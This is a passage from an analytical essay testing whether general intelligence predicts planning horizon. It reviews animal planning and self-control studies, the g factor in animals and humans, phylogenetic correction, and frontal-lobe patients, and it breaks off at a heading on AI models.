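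This reply is convincing for hibernation, but the evidence on food storing is more mixed. Scrub-jays have such a strong urge to store things that they will hide stones when they have no suitable food, which doesn't look like a considered response to winter. But in one experiment that Amodio and colleagues describe, jays learned to stop storing a food that had always gone bad by the time they recovered it. A jay may inherit the urge to store food and learn what to store and where. Raby's experiment concerns the learned part, over an interval of a single night.

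So inherited behaviour does not contradict Dung's prediction, but it shows that the time between an action and its benefit is a poor measure of planning. Marmots would rank above chimpanzees on that measure alone. A better measure is how far ahead an animal can adjust its behaviour when the future changes in a way its ancestors never encountered.

### The longest delays and the longest chains

The table gives the longest delay and the largest number of dependent steps in these experiments. Taking, making, storing or using an object counts as a step, as does each choice in the rats' task, but carrying and waiting do not.

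| Species | Longest delay | Most dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bonobo | 14 hours | 2 |
| Orangutan | 14 hours | 2 |
| Chimpanzee | 70 minutes | 2 |
| Raven | 17 hours | 2 |
| New Caledonian crow | 10 minutes | 3, in a different experiment |
| Western scrub-jay | overnight | 2 |
| Rat | a few seconds | 2 |

Only one bonobo and one orangutan attempted the 14-hour delay, and each was the best performer of its species. The crows' three steps and ten-minute wait come from separate experiments, so no crow had to do both at once. The long delays in this table go with very short plans, such as keeping a tube until morning.

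None of these experiments measured a maximum planning horizon, which would require lengthening the delay or adding steps until the animals failed. The researchers tested one or two delays chosen in advance, and animals that passed at the shorter delay generally passed at the longer one too. The two apes did about as well overnight as the group had after an hour, and the ravens did better after 17 hours than after 15 minutes, though by then they had also had more practice. Either the animals' horizons extend well beyond a night or, as Lind's model implies, waiting was not what made the tasks difficult.

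The table therefore doesn't show which species plan furthest ahead. The chimpanzee's 70 minutes and the raven's 17 hours are how long the experimenters waited before returning with the food. A fairer comparison would train several species in the same way on a task like the crows', in which the right tool depends on what the animal has just seen, and then lengthen the wait from minutes to hours to days.

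## Comparisons across species and among individual animals

Experiments on a few trained animals can show that a crow or an ape plans, but Dung's prediction concerns whether animals with more general intelligence also plan further ahead. Testing it requires a measure of general intelligence in animals, and researchers disagree about whether animals have general intelligence.

### The general factor within a species

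According to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), the evidence for a g factor is best in mice. In a typical battery, each mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, tell odours apart, and find its way around a maze and a pool. Mice that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, and a single factor usually explains 30–40% of the variance, close to the 40% Burkart and colleagues give for humans. Mice with higher scores also searched a complex maze more efficiently. In one sample of 43 mice, fear, general activity and sharp senses did not account for the factor.

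In mice, g correlates most strongly with selective attention, then with how many items a mouse can keep in mind, and only weakly with how long it can keep them there. In a study of 21 mice, g was unrelated to how well they remembered a maze 30 days later. So g in mice seems to reflect how much an animal can handle at once more than how long it can remember it. If planning works the same way, g would help more with plans that have many parts than with plans for the distant future.

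The results for chimpanzees conflict. Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed 106 chimpanzees' scores on 15 tasks and found two factors, one of them for spatial tasks, but no g. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from almost the same battery and did find g, and about half of its variation was heritable. Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers "rotate" the factors, which means adjusting them so that each task is associated mainly with one factor. Rotation spreads the variance that tasks share across the factors and can hide a general factor. In Hopkins's data, g appeared only when the factors were not rotated.

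A first factor that explains a third of the variance also sounds more impressive than it is. If a battery has *k* tasks and every pair of them correlates at *r*, the first component explains a share of

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k} .$$

If six tasks correlate with one another at only 0.2, the first component explains 33% of the variance. In a sample of 20 animals, six unrelated tasks will typically give about 30% by chance. Several bird studies are in this range, including one of 16 New Zealand robins (34%) and one of 21 bowerbirds (27.5%), each with six tasks. Chance would seldom make all six tasks load in the same direction, so the signs of the loadings are better evidence of a general factor than the percentage is.

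Averaging the correlations avoids this problem. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of tasks and found a mean of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Poirier considers this rather weak support for general intelligence in animals. But by the formula above, a correlation of 0.185 in a six-task battery gives a first component that explains 32% of the variance, similar to the results of the mouse studies that Burkart and colleagues find convincing. The two reviews disagree mainly about what to call this weak but consistent pattern, and less about the data.

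The true correlations are probably higher than 0.185, because an animal's score on a short test is partly luck. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 is observed as 0.185. Different upbringings can also hide a general ability. Burkart and colleagues point out that chimpanzees from tool-using communities readily see a stick as a tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't, so a battery that includes tool use partly measures where an animal grew up.

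But noise does not explain every low correlation. Manuel Bohn and colleagues followed 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans for 18 months, and Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence* (2026) reports that the differences between individuals were stable over that time. Scores that were mostly luck would not be stable. Yet the apes' results on different social tasks did not correlate at all.

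Even a clear positive pattern would not show what caused it. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, accuse Burkart and colleagues of confusing a pattern in test scores with the processes that produce them. General intelligence, they write, is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Burkart and colleagues themselves describe a model in which a young animal's mental abilities start out independent and then help one another develop, as better attention helps memory and better memory helps learning. Adult scores then correlate even though no single general ability ever existed. A general factor calculated from these scores could still predict how far ahead an animal plans, but breeding or training animals for higher scores would not necessarily make them plan further ahead.

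### Ranking species

Species differ from one another far more than members of one species do, so a general factor should be easier to find across species. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined results from nine kinds of laboratory task, such as getting round obstacles and following hidden objects, for 24 groups of primates. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single general score correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, and great apes ranked highest.

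Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) used reports of natural behaviour instead. They compiled published cases of innovation, social learning, tool use, tactical deception and extractive foraging (getting at food that is buried or encased) for 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the variance and correlated with brain size, Deaner's scores and performance on learning tasks in captivity. That agreement is the best evidence for a species-level factor, since field reports and laboratory tests have different weaknesses.

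Differences in how closely people have watched each species bias the field reports. Scientists will report more cases of deception in a chimpanzee population they have followed for decades than in a nocturnal lemur that few have studied. Adjusting for the number of publications helps, but observers may also be quicker to see deception in an animal they already think is clever. None of the five behaviours is a measure of planning. Extractive foraging comes closest, but an animal can crack a nut without planning more than a minute ahead.

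When researchers analyse individuals from several species together, the general factor tends to disappear. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) used results from 99 individuals of seven primate species on 17 tasks, and Burkart and colleagues report that these results fitted neither a g nor a species-level factor. They attribute this to individual scores being noisier than species averages, and to several of the seven species being too similar in general ability for the differences to show. Conversely, a sample that runs from lemurs to great apes will produce a large general factor partly because the species at its extremes differ so much in ability, and that factor may not help much in deciding which of two apes plans further ahead.

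Bräuer and colleagues reject a single scale of intelligence. They argue that skills such as tool use, cooperation and taking another's perspective each evolve separately in response to particular pressures, and that researchers expect them to occur together only because they do in humans. For example, domesticated animals such as dogs often follow a human's pointing finger to hidden food, while apes mostly fail unless they have lived closely with people. This doesn't make dogs more intelligent than apes, because wild apes compete for food and rarely inform one another about anything, so helpful pointing means little to them.

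A bird can even be very good at one task and very bad at another that looks the same. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, describes the reed warbler, which can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own when the difference is extremely subtle, but then feeds a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young. This is probably because spotting the eggs works so well that warblers seldom need to spot the chicks. If planning evolves in the same piecemeal way, how far ahead a species plans when storing food may be a poor guide to how far ahead it plans in other tasks, and no guide to its general intelligence.

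The Technical Intelligence Hypothesis, one of the theories that Bräuer and colleagues criticise, would predict the opposite. It holds that great apes' complicated ways of handling food with tools gave rise to a general ability to make flexible plans, which they could then use in dealing with one another. If so, planning is part of what makes apes generally intelligent, and Dung's correlation follows, at least for apes. Bräuer and colleagues grant that there is evidence for each theory they criticise, but object that each explains a whole set of skills by a single pressure.

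Their examples show that skills are not perfectly correlated, but the skills could still be moderately correlated. A factor that explains 65% of the variance still allows exceptions like the ones involving warblers and pointing fingers. The dispute is hard to settle because the examples come from across the animal kingdom, while the large statistical comparisons are mostly of primates.

### Patience and g in chimpanzees, jays and cuttlefish

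No study described so far relates general intelligence to anything like a planning horizon. Experiments on delay of gratification come closest. An animal that gives up a small reward now for a better one later sacrifices a short-term goal, as Dung's behavioural test for planning requires, though the horizon is not long.

*Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence* (Beran and Hopkins, 2018) tested 40 chimpanzees on a battery of physical and social tasks, none of which directly measured self-control, and on a hybrid delay task. In the delay task, the animal first chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. If it chooses the larger one, food items pile up one at a time within its reach, and the supply stops as soon as it eats any. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (Beran, 2015) notes that capuchin monkeys often chose the larger reward but started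 eating so early that they got less than the smaller reward.

In all three phases of testing, a chimpanzee's g was most closely related to how efficiently it waited once it had chosen to, and less closely to how often it chose to wait. The opposite result would have been more helpful for Dung's purposes, because the animal weighs the future against the present when it chooses, whereas during the wait it has to hold itself back while looking at food. Chimpanzee intelligence was therefore more closely associated with carrying out a decision than with making a farsighted one. The choice is hard to interpret, however, because a chimpanzee that knows it will give in after ten seconds is right to take the smaller reward.

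Hopkins, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with better task-based delay of gratification skills*, studied 88 chimpanzees and found that those that delayed gratification more efficiently were rated more intelligent and less impulsive. The sample is the largest of its kind, but ratings are a weaker measure than tests because people may mistake calmness for intelligence. Efficiency also rose with age in males and fell with age in females, which a simple link with intelligence would not predict.

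The strongest correlation comes from a very small sample of ten Eurasian jays. In *Waiting for a better possibility*, Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022) gave the jays five tasks on spatial memory, hidden objects and learning. Each jay then saw food in two drawers through a transparent cover. One drawer held bread or cheese and opened at once. The other held a mealworm, which every jay preferred, and opened after 5 to 320 seconds if the bird had not taken the bread or cheese. When the mealworm was visible but permanently out of reach, the jays took the bread or cheese, so they had not simply learned to sit still.

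The jays' longest waits ranged from 20 to 320 seconds with their second-favourite food available immediately. Waiting time and rank on the five tasks had a Kendall correlation of 0.956. If there were no ties, this means that 44 of the 45 possible pairs of birds were in the same order on both measures. With the third-favourite food, the correlation was 0.722, but that comparison lacked the most patient bird, which had stopped wanting the immediate food. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a correlation than no correlation, were about 210 and 10 respectively.

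One component explained 93.4% of the variance in the jays' five scores, which is suspiciously high. It implies that the tasks correlated with one another at about 0.92 on average, five times Poirier's figure for animals generally. Either general intelligence explains far more of the differences among these ten jays than it does among mice or humans, or something else affected all their scores. Motivation could plausibly have done so, because the birds worked for food in every task. A jay that cares more about the reward, or is more at ease with the apparatus, might try harder at the puzzles and also wait longer for a mealworm.

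Schnell and colleagues consider another explanation, that quicker learners worked out sooner which drawer would open. They reply that performance on all five tasks was similarly related to waiting, and that four of the tasks did not test inhibition. This makes it unlikely that inhibition explains the whole link, but it doesn't rule out learning speed, since three of the five were learning tasks. The birds also often waited until about their personal limit and then gave up, which counts against foresight, because a jay that knew how long the delay would be should have taken the bread at the start. Schnell and colleagues infer that the jays may not have been able to anticipate the length of the delay.

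The pattern may extend to cuttlefish. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), Alexandra Schnell and colleagues found that cuttlefish would wait 50 to 130 seconds for better food, and that those that waited longer were better learners. The learning test was a single reversal task, in which the animal first learns that one of two signs brings food and then has to switch to the other. Like waiting, switching requires the animal to hold back a response, in this case one that used to work, and one task cannot measure general intelligence. The study had six cuttlefish, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* mentions two more that refused to take part, and animals that drop out are unlikely to be typical in motivation.

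A correlation estimated from a small sample can be far off even when it is statistically significant. The table shows the range of true correlations compatible with an observed ordinary correlation of 0.5 at each sample size.

| Sample | Animals | 95% confidence interval around an observed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuttlefish | 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| Eurasian jays | 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| Chimpanzees, 2018 | 40 | 0.22 to 0.70 |
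| Chimpanzees, 2024 | 88 | 0.32 to 0.64 |

With ten animals, only a correlation above about 0.63 counts as significant, so the small studies that report a significant link will tend to overstate its strength.

Even if the link is real, it is a link with waiting, which may not require planning. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on domestic chickens, notes that the relation between self-control and planning for the future needs clarifying. A waiting jay can see the mealworm throughout and only has to do nothing, for 320 seconds at most. An animal could succeed with learned values alone, like Lind's simulated ravens. An animal can also plan without having to wait, as when it chooses a route to food and immediately follows it. Eurasian jays give a further reason to doubt that patience is a sign of planning, because they wait well but Amodio and colleagues found no sign of planning in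 their food storing.

### Self-control across species

In the largest comparison of species, framed as a study of self-control, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species. In the first, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, watched someone move it to another, and then had to search the new place rather than the old one. In the second, the animal learned to reach into the side of an opaque cylinder for food, and then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of bumping into the front. A species' absolute brain volume was the best predictor of its success.

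Beran objects that neither task tests self-control as he defines it. An animal at the transparent cylinder has to resist reaching straight for the reward it sees, but it has no smaller, sooner reward to choose instead. He considers the experiment an impressive study of motor inhibition. If he is right, it is further from planning than the chimpanzee and jay studies are. The cylinder task also favors animals whose eyes and limbs are better suited to looking through clear plastic and reaching round a corner.

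Burkart and colleagues compared MacLean's inhibition scores with Deaner's general factor in the 11 primate species that had both. General intelligence accounted for about two thirds of the variation in inhibition (adjusted r² = 0.66), a correlation of roughly 0.8. With 11 species, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.5 to 0.95. Because the two sets of scores came from separate data, this is one of the better pieces of evidence that general intelligence is linked across species to some kind of control over behaviour.

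Their calculation corrects for ancestry, which any comparison of species has to do. Closely related species resemble each other because they inherited most of their traits from the same ancestor. Ten patient species of one genus may all owe their patience to a single evolutionary change, so counting them as ten pieces of evidence exaggerates the sample. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Species A1 and A2 separated half a million years ago, and so did B1 and B2, but the two pairs have been separate for 50 million years:

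| Species | Intelligence score | Longest wait in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 31 |
| A2 | 11 | 30 |
| B1 | 20 | 61 |
| B2 | 21 | 60 |

The correlation between intelligence and waiting time is 0.99 if the four species are treated as independent data points. But within each pair, the more intelligent species waits slightly less, and the positive correlation comes entirely from the one ancient evolutionary split between the two pairs.

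The correction analyzes differences between relatives instead of the species' own values. If traits drift at random, differences grow with the square root of time, so a researcher divides each difference by the square root of the total evolutionary time between the two sides, measured here in millions of years. Within each pair, two lines of half a million years add up to one million, so the differences stay at +1 for intelligence and −1 for waiting. Between the pairs, two lines of 50 million years add up to 100 million, so the differences between the pair averages shrink from 10 and 30 to 1 and 3. The four species therefore yield three independent comparisons. The two traits differ in opposite directions in two of these and in the same direction in the third, and the correlation across all three is below 0.2.

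Burkart and colleagues used phylogenetic generalised least squares, which builds the same idea into a regression. An ordinary regression assumes that each species' departure from the fitted line is independent of the others. This method instead assumes that the departures are correlated in proportion to the ancestry species share, so close relatives count as less than fully independent evidence. Its results depend on an accurate family tree and a reasonable model of how traits change.

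Correcting for ancestry doesn't remove other causes that affect both traits, most obviously body size. In a study that illustrates this, Jeffrey Stevens (2014) compared 13 primate species on real choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Beran regards such choices as clearer evidence about self-control than MacLean's tasks. Waiting time correlated with a combination of body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range, but neither relative brain size nor social group size predicted it.

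Large primates have slower metabolisms and longer lives than small ones, so they can wait longer for food regardless of intelligence. They also have larger brains in absolute terms. Because Stevens used brain size as a stand-in for cognitive ability, his result fits both the theory that intelligence makes species patient and the theory that body size does. Cuttlefish are evidence against a simple version of either theory. They are small and only distantly related to primates, yet they waited about two minutes for better food, which is comparable to some large-brained vertebrates. Schnell and colleagues suggest that sitting still to avoid predators may have favoured patience in cuttlefish.

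### Measuring horizon and intelligence in the same animals

None of these studies measured how far ahead an animal plans and compared it with a broad set of other abilities, though the methods to do so exist. The planning task could be the tool-choice task used with crows, with the wait lengthened until each animal fails. A second version would add steps instead of time. Scoring the two versions separately would show whether g helps with complicated plans but not with distant ones, as the mouse results suggest it might.

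The intelligence battery would have to exclude tests of waiting and inhibition as well as planning. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation, the study would need about 29 animals if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3. Most laboratories have too few corvids for this, but the larger chimpanzee colonies have enough animals. Hopkins's team tested 99 chimpanzees and retested 86 of them two years later. Researchers would also have to record how hungry, bold and attentive each animal was, because these can affect performance. Burkart and colleagues report that female marmosets and tamarins seem to outperform males at solving problems. Males spend more time looking out for danger, however, and the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for whether they were attending to the task.

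Each animal should also take a test of patience, to show whether general intelligence predicts planning beyond what patience explains. Let *r* be the correlation between intelligence and horizon, *p* that between intelligence and patience, and *q* that between patience and horizon. The correlation between intelligence and horizon among equally patient animals is then

$$\frac{r - pq}{\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)}} .$$

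If *r* is 0.5, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.7, this comes to only 0.14. A sizeable correlation between intelligence and planning would then mostly reflect differences in how well animals can hold back. Whether that counts against Dung depends on whether patience confounds the measurement or is one of the ways intelligence makes long plans possible. Training patience alone and checking whether planning horizons lengthen would help to decide.

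Comparing species is harder. A study would have to give the same task to animals with hands, beaks and trunks, train each species a similar amount, and include species from many separate branches of the family tree. A study of twenty monkey species and twenty crow species would provide little more than one informative comparison if the only large difference in planning were between the two groups.

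## Human test scores and brain injuries

Researchers can recruit hundreds of people and give them longer and more varied tests than chimpanzees or jays can take. That makes humans the best species for testing one reading of Dung's claim, that individuals with higher g plan further ahead than others of their species. Brain injuries provide a different kind of evidence, because an injury can ruin someone's planning while leaving their IQ high.

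### Money now or money later

Delay discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Psychologists measure it by offering people choices such as $50 today or $100 in 30 days, and changing the amounts until the person has no preference. They often fit the answers to the curve

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where V is what an amount A is worth today if it arrives after D days, and *k* is the person's discount rate. Someone who finds $50 today and $100 in 30 days equally attractive has a *k* of about 0.033. To someone with a *k* of 0.01, the later $100 is worth $77 today, so that person would wait.

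*Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 26 results from 24 studies and found that more intelligent people discount delayed rewards less, with an average correlation of −0.23. If both traits follow a bell curve, this means that the more intelligent of two random people is also the more patient about 57% of the time. The link did not depend on the type of intelligence or the measure of discounting, but it was weaker when payment involved chance, such as when experimenters paid out one randomly selected choice. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports that large studies since then have found correlations of 0.17 to 0.31 in size.

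Part of the link may come from arithmetic. Doubling your money in 30 days is a far better return than any bank offers, and someone who notices this has a reason to wait even if they care little about next month. A discount rate, like the discount factor γ, also doesn't show whether someone can work out how to get a distant reward.

### Tower puzzles and two-step choices

The Tower of London puzzle tests how well people can work out a plan. *Planning abilities of children* describes a version in which three coloured balls sit on three pegs of different heights, and the child moves them one at a time to match a picture, using as few moves as possible. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, tend to do better at such puzzles. This is to be expected, because a tower puzzle is an unfamiliar problem, much like the items in a fluid intelligence test.

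Researchers also disagree about what the puzzle measures. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* lists high-level control, lower-level procedural planning and working memory as candidates, and notes that different scoring methods may measure different things. Even a high correlation between puzzle scores and fluid intelligence would therefore be weak evidence about how people plan a month ahead.

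The two-step task, a human version of the test that Miller and colleagues gave to rats, measures goal-directed control. A person picks one of two symbols, each of which usually leads to its own pair of further options, and then chooses again for a reward. In *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood*, children who relied more on their knowledge of where each choice leads had larger working memory spans (r = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.46) and lost less time when switching between tasks (r = −0.30). *Processing speed enhances model-based over model-free reinforcement learning* reports that faster adults were also more goal-directed, provided they had good working memory. Since working memory and speed both contribute to intelligence scores, these results suggest a modest, indirect link between goal-directed control and general ability.

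*Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out that the two-step task and tower puzzles can show that someone looks ahead, but not how far ahead they could look if a problem required it. The two-step task requires only two steps of foresight, and a person can consider every possibility. Tower puzzles are also fairly simple.

*Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* directly estimated how many steps ahead about fifty younger and older adults planned, and found that this planning depth correlated at 0.37 and 0.32 with two indicators of fluid intelligence. But the older adults planned fewer steps ahead and scored lower on both indicators, and neither indicator predicted planning depth once the analysis included age group and response time.

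Pooling groups can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within them, as with the three invented species in the first section. But controlling for age can remove too much of the correlation if people plan less deeply in old age partly because their fluid intelligence has declined. The study also had too few people to rule out a moderate correlation within each age group.

### Looking ahead in a board game

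*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game with far more room to plan ahead. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so no player can consider them all.

Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred how far ahead people looked from the moves they made. Their computer model gives each position a quick score by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then explores the most promising line of play, discards options that look bad, and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. The researchers adjusted the model's settings to match each player's choices as closely as possible. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play that the adjusted model finds, counting both sides' moves.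 In games between people, the model correctly predicted about 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it.

Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, even though they played faster. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose by about 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth increased by roughly one move over 100 games.

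The absolute depths are less certain than the increase with practice. The model estimates that most players look four to six moves ahead, which is more than players themselves report. The estimates are lower if the model stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change, but depth grows with practice either way. When the researchers varied the time limit, players with 20 seconds per move looked about 0.6 moves further ahead than players with 5 seconds, but they didn't play any better, perhaps because they also overlooked more patterns.

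Practised players were better at rebuilding a board from memory, especially the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice makes these patterns easier to see, so a player can evaluate more positions in the same time. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) relates the result to a long dispute about whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. If van Opheusden and colleagues are right, recognising patterns lets players look further ahead.

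Five sessions of a board game made players plan further ahead but are unlikely to have raised their general intelligence. How far ahead a person plans therefore depends partly on experience with the task, as we would expect from Jiang and colleagues' argument about accurate models. None of the experiments included an intelligence test, so we don't know whether more intelligent players started with deeper plans or improved faster. A study of general ability would have to compare people with equal practice, because an average player who has played a thousand games may plan further ahead than a brilliant beginner. It would also have to use more than one game, because these experiments don't show that deeper planning at four-in-a-row carries over to other tasks.

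### High IQ and disordered days

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is strong and another is weak. The best-known dissociation between intelligence and planning is the case of EVR, an accountant who lost much of the lower and inner part of both frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported in 1985 that his IQ afterwards was still in the superior range. But he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business venture that others had warned him against, and divorced twice. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus, seating and atmosphere without choosing one.

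In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) found a way to measure this kind of trouble. Their three patients had head injuries involving the front of the brain, and all three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception.

In the Multiple Errands Test, a patient goes to a shopping street with a list of errands and some rules to follow, such as spending as little money as possible. Some errands are easy, such as buying a brown loaf, while others take more thought, such as finding out the information needed to send a postcard. Most healthy adults could easily do any one of these errands. The hard part is ordering them sensibly and keeping track of the list and the rules without prompting. In the Six Element Test, the patient has 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks at a desk.

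All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argue that the patients couldn't bring an earlier intention back to mind after a delay when nothing around them prompted it. Such a patient might decide to spend two and a half minutes on each task, start the first, and never think of stopping. The patient's plan may be good even though they don't follow it, so the ability to make a coherent plan and the ability to carry it out need separate tests.

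### A man who could not picture tomorrow

A motorcycle accident in 1981 left Kent Cochrane, whom researchers called KC, with extensive brain damage. *Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge* (Tulving, Schacter and colleagues, 1988) reports that he had normal intelligence and relatively well-preserved reasoning but could not remember a single event from his own life. He also couldn't imagine his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would do tomorrow, KC could not answer and described his state of mind as "blank", according to WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’*.

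Many scientists concluded that KC lived in a permanent present. The philosopher Carl Craver disagrees, and some evidence supports him. In 2012 Donna Kwan, Craver and colleagues reported that KC discounted future money at a normal rate. He could prefer a larger sum next year to a smaller one now, even though he couldn't picture himself spending it. So a person can care about the future in this sense without being able to imagine any particular event in it.

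KC's choices were hypothetical, however. Patt (2023) gave people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus both a standard task with hypothetical rewards and a new one in which they sat through the delays and received the rewards. Only the task with real delays showed involvement of the hippocampus. Most human studies of discounting have asked about imaginary sums, so they may miss a problem that would affect someone who has to wait.

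Discover's *The Brain* describes a woman who could solve a complex puzzle that required planning several steps ahead, but had no answer when doctors asked what she might be doing at any time beyond the next day. Her difficulty was with the time a plan spans rather than the number of steps in it, so tower puzzles and board games would not have revealed it.

### Losses that IQ tests miss

*Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) responds to cases like EVR. The usual IQ test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, includes questions about vocabulary and general knowledge, which people can answer from what they learned before their injury. Duncan and colleagues gave tests of fluid intelligence to patients whose Wechsler IQs were still superior, and found losses of 20 to 60 points. Because fluid intelligence is more closely related to g than knowledge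 is, these patients had lost a good deal of general intelligence. EVR's high IQ came from the Wechsler scale, so it doesn't show that his fluid intelligence was intact.

In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), Roca, Parr and colleagues tested how much this explains. They gave 44 patients with frontal lobe damage and 33 healthy people the Culture Fair, a fluid intelligence test made up of problems with geometrical figures. The patients' average IQ was 91, against 104 for the healthy group, although the two groups had similar estimated IQs before the patients' injuries. The researchers then adjusted for the difference in Culture Fair scores and checked whether the patients still did worse on other tests. A smaller group of 21 patients took a second set of tests, along with 25 new healthy participants.

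One of these was the Hotel Task, a more realistic version of the Six Element Test. The participant has 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, and should also press a button to open and close the garage doors at set times. The ideal is to spend three minutes on each job, and the score is the total deviation from that in seconds. Spending all 15 minutes on one job would give a score of 1,440.

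| Test | Patients | Healthy participants | Significant deficit after adjusting for fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting, errors in finding a changing rule | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Verbal fluency, words in three minutes | 34 | 42 | No |
| Gambling, safe choices minus risky ones | −1 | 14 | No |
| Hotel Task, seconds from ideal | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Explaining proverbs, out of 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
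| Recognising social blunders, out of 20 | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |

The most surprising result is that loss of fluid intelligence was enough to account for these patients' poor choices on the gambling test. The test requires giving up immediate gains for later ones, because two decks of cards bring large wins but occasional heavy losses, while the other two bring small wins and a long-run profit. Roca and colleagues caution that people with damage to the lower inner part of both frontal lobes, as EVR had, may have a more specific problem with risk.

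A deficit that is no longer significant may still exist, especially in a sample this small. The fluency deficit came close to significance after adjustment (p = 0.07), and a different group of frontal patients in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* still had a clear one. The Hotel deficit has been more consistent. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) found it again with a shorter version of the task in 32 patients with injuries in various parts of the brain.

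Smith and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between patients and healthy participants fluid intelligence accounts for. The patients were on average 335 seconds from the ideal and the healthy participants 158, a gap of 177 seconds. Within each group, each extra IQ point on the Culture Fair went with a score about 4 seconds closer to the ideal. The patients averaged 11 points lower, which accounts for about 42 seconds, or about a quarter of the gap. Errors in measuring fluid intelligence make this an underestimate, but even if only 70% of the variation in Culture Fair scores reflected real differences, the figure would rise only to 60 seconds.

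### Shared and separate mechanisms

The evidence is mixed on whether the rest of the gap comes from damage to a single planning mechanism. Roca and colleagues found some evidence that it does, since patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe did worse on several tests than expected from their fluid intelligence. Smith and colleagues did not find the same pattern. In their patients, loss of fluid intelligence was related to damage in a particular network of frontal and parietal regions, but poor Hotel scores were associated with injuries scattered across the brain.

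Smith and colleagues also tried to isolate one likely cause of trouble in the Hotel Task, getting absorbed in a job and failing to leave it. They had people switch between judging pictures and judging words after 4, 6 or 12 trials of the same kind. Patients took two thirds of a second longer to switch after 12 trials than after 4, but healthy participants took no longer. However, patients' performance on this test was unrelated to their performance on the Hotel Task (r = −0.01). Smith and colleagues conclude that tasks resembling everyday life combine so many abilities that damage almost anywhere in the brain can disrupt them, for different reasons in different patients.

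Intelligence and planning can correlate across people even if an injury can separate them. Arm length and leg length, for example, correlate strongly across people, but losing an arm doesn't change the length of a person's legs. A correlation among healthy people depends on how much each contributing ability varies from person to person. If nearly everyone can remember to stop one job and start another, this ability adds little to the differences among healthy people, even though losing it is disastrous. EVR and the patients of Shallice and Burgess are therefore compatible with a strong correlation in the general population. The reason to doubt a strong correlation in humans is that the measured ones are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and some of those involve only working memory or speed.

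The patients show that general intelligence isn't sufficient for organised planning. KC is the clearest case because his reasoning was relatively well preserved. Showing that general intelligence is also unnecessary would require evidence from people with low fluid intelligence who still make and carry out good long-range plans. Such people have little reason to see a neurologist, so they are unlikely to appear in patient studies.

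The correlations might rise if researchers combined several planning tests into one score, as they do for intelligence, but this works only if the tests measure something in common. Among the 30 healthy people in Smith and colleagues' study, scores on the three lifelike tasks were not significantly correlated with each other, though the sample is too small to rule out modest correlations. If larger studies find none, people have no single capacity for planning that general intelligence could correlate with, and researchers using a scale like Dung's would have to specify which kind of planning it measures.

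## Comparing AI models on general capability and length of tasks

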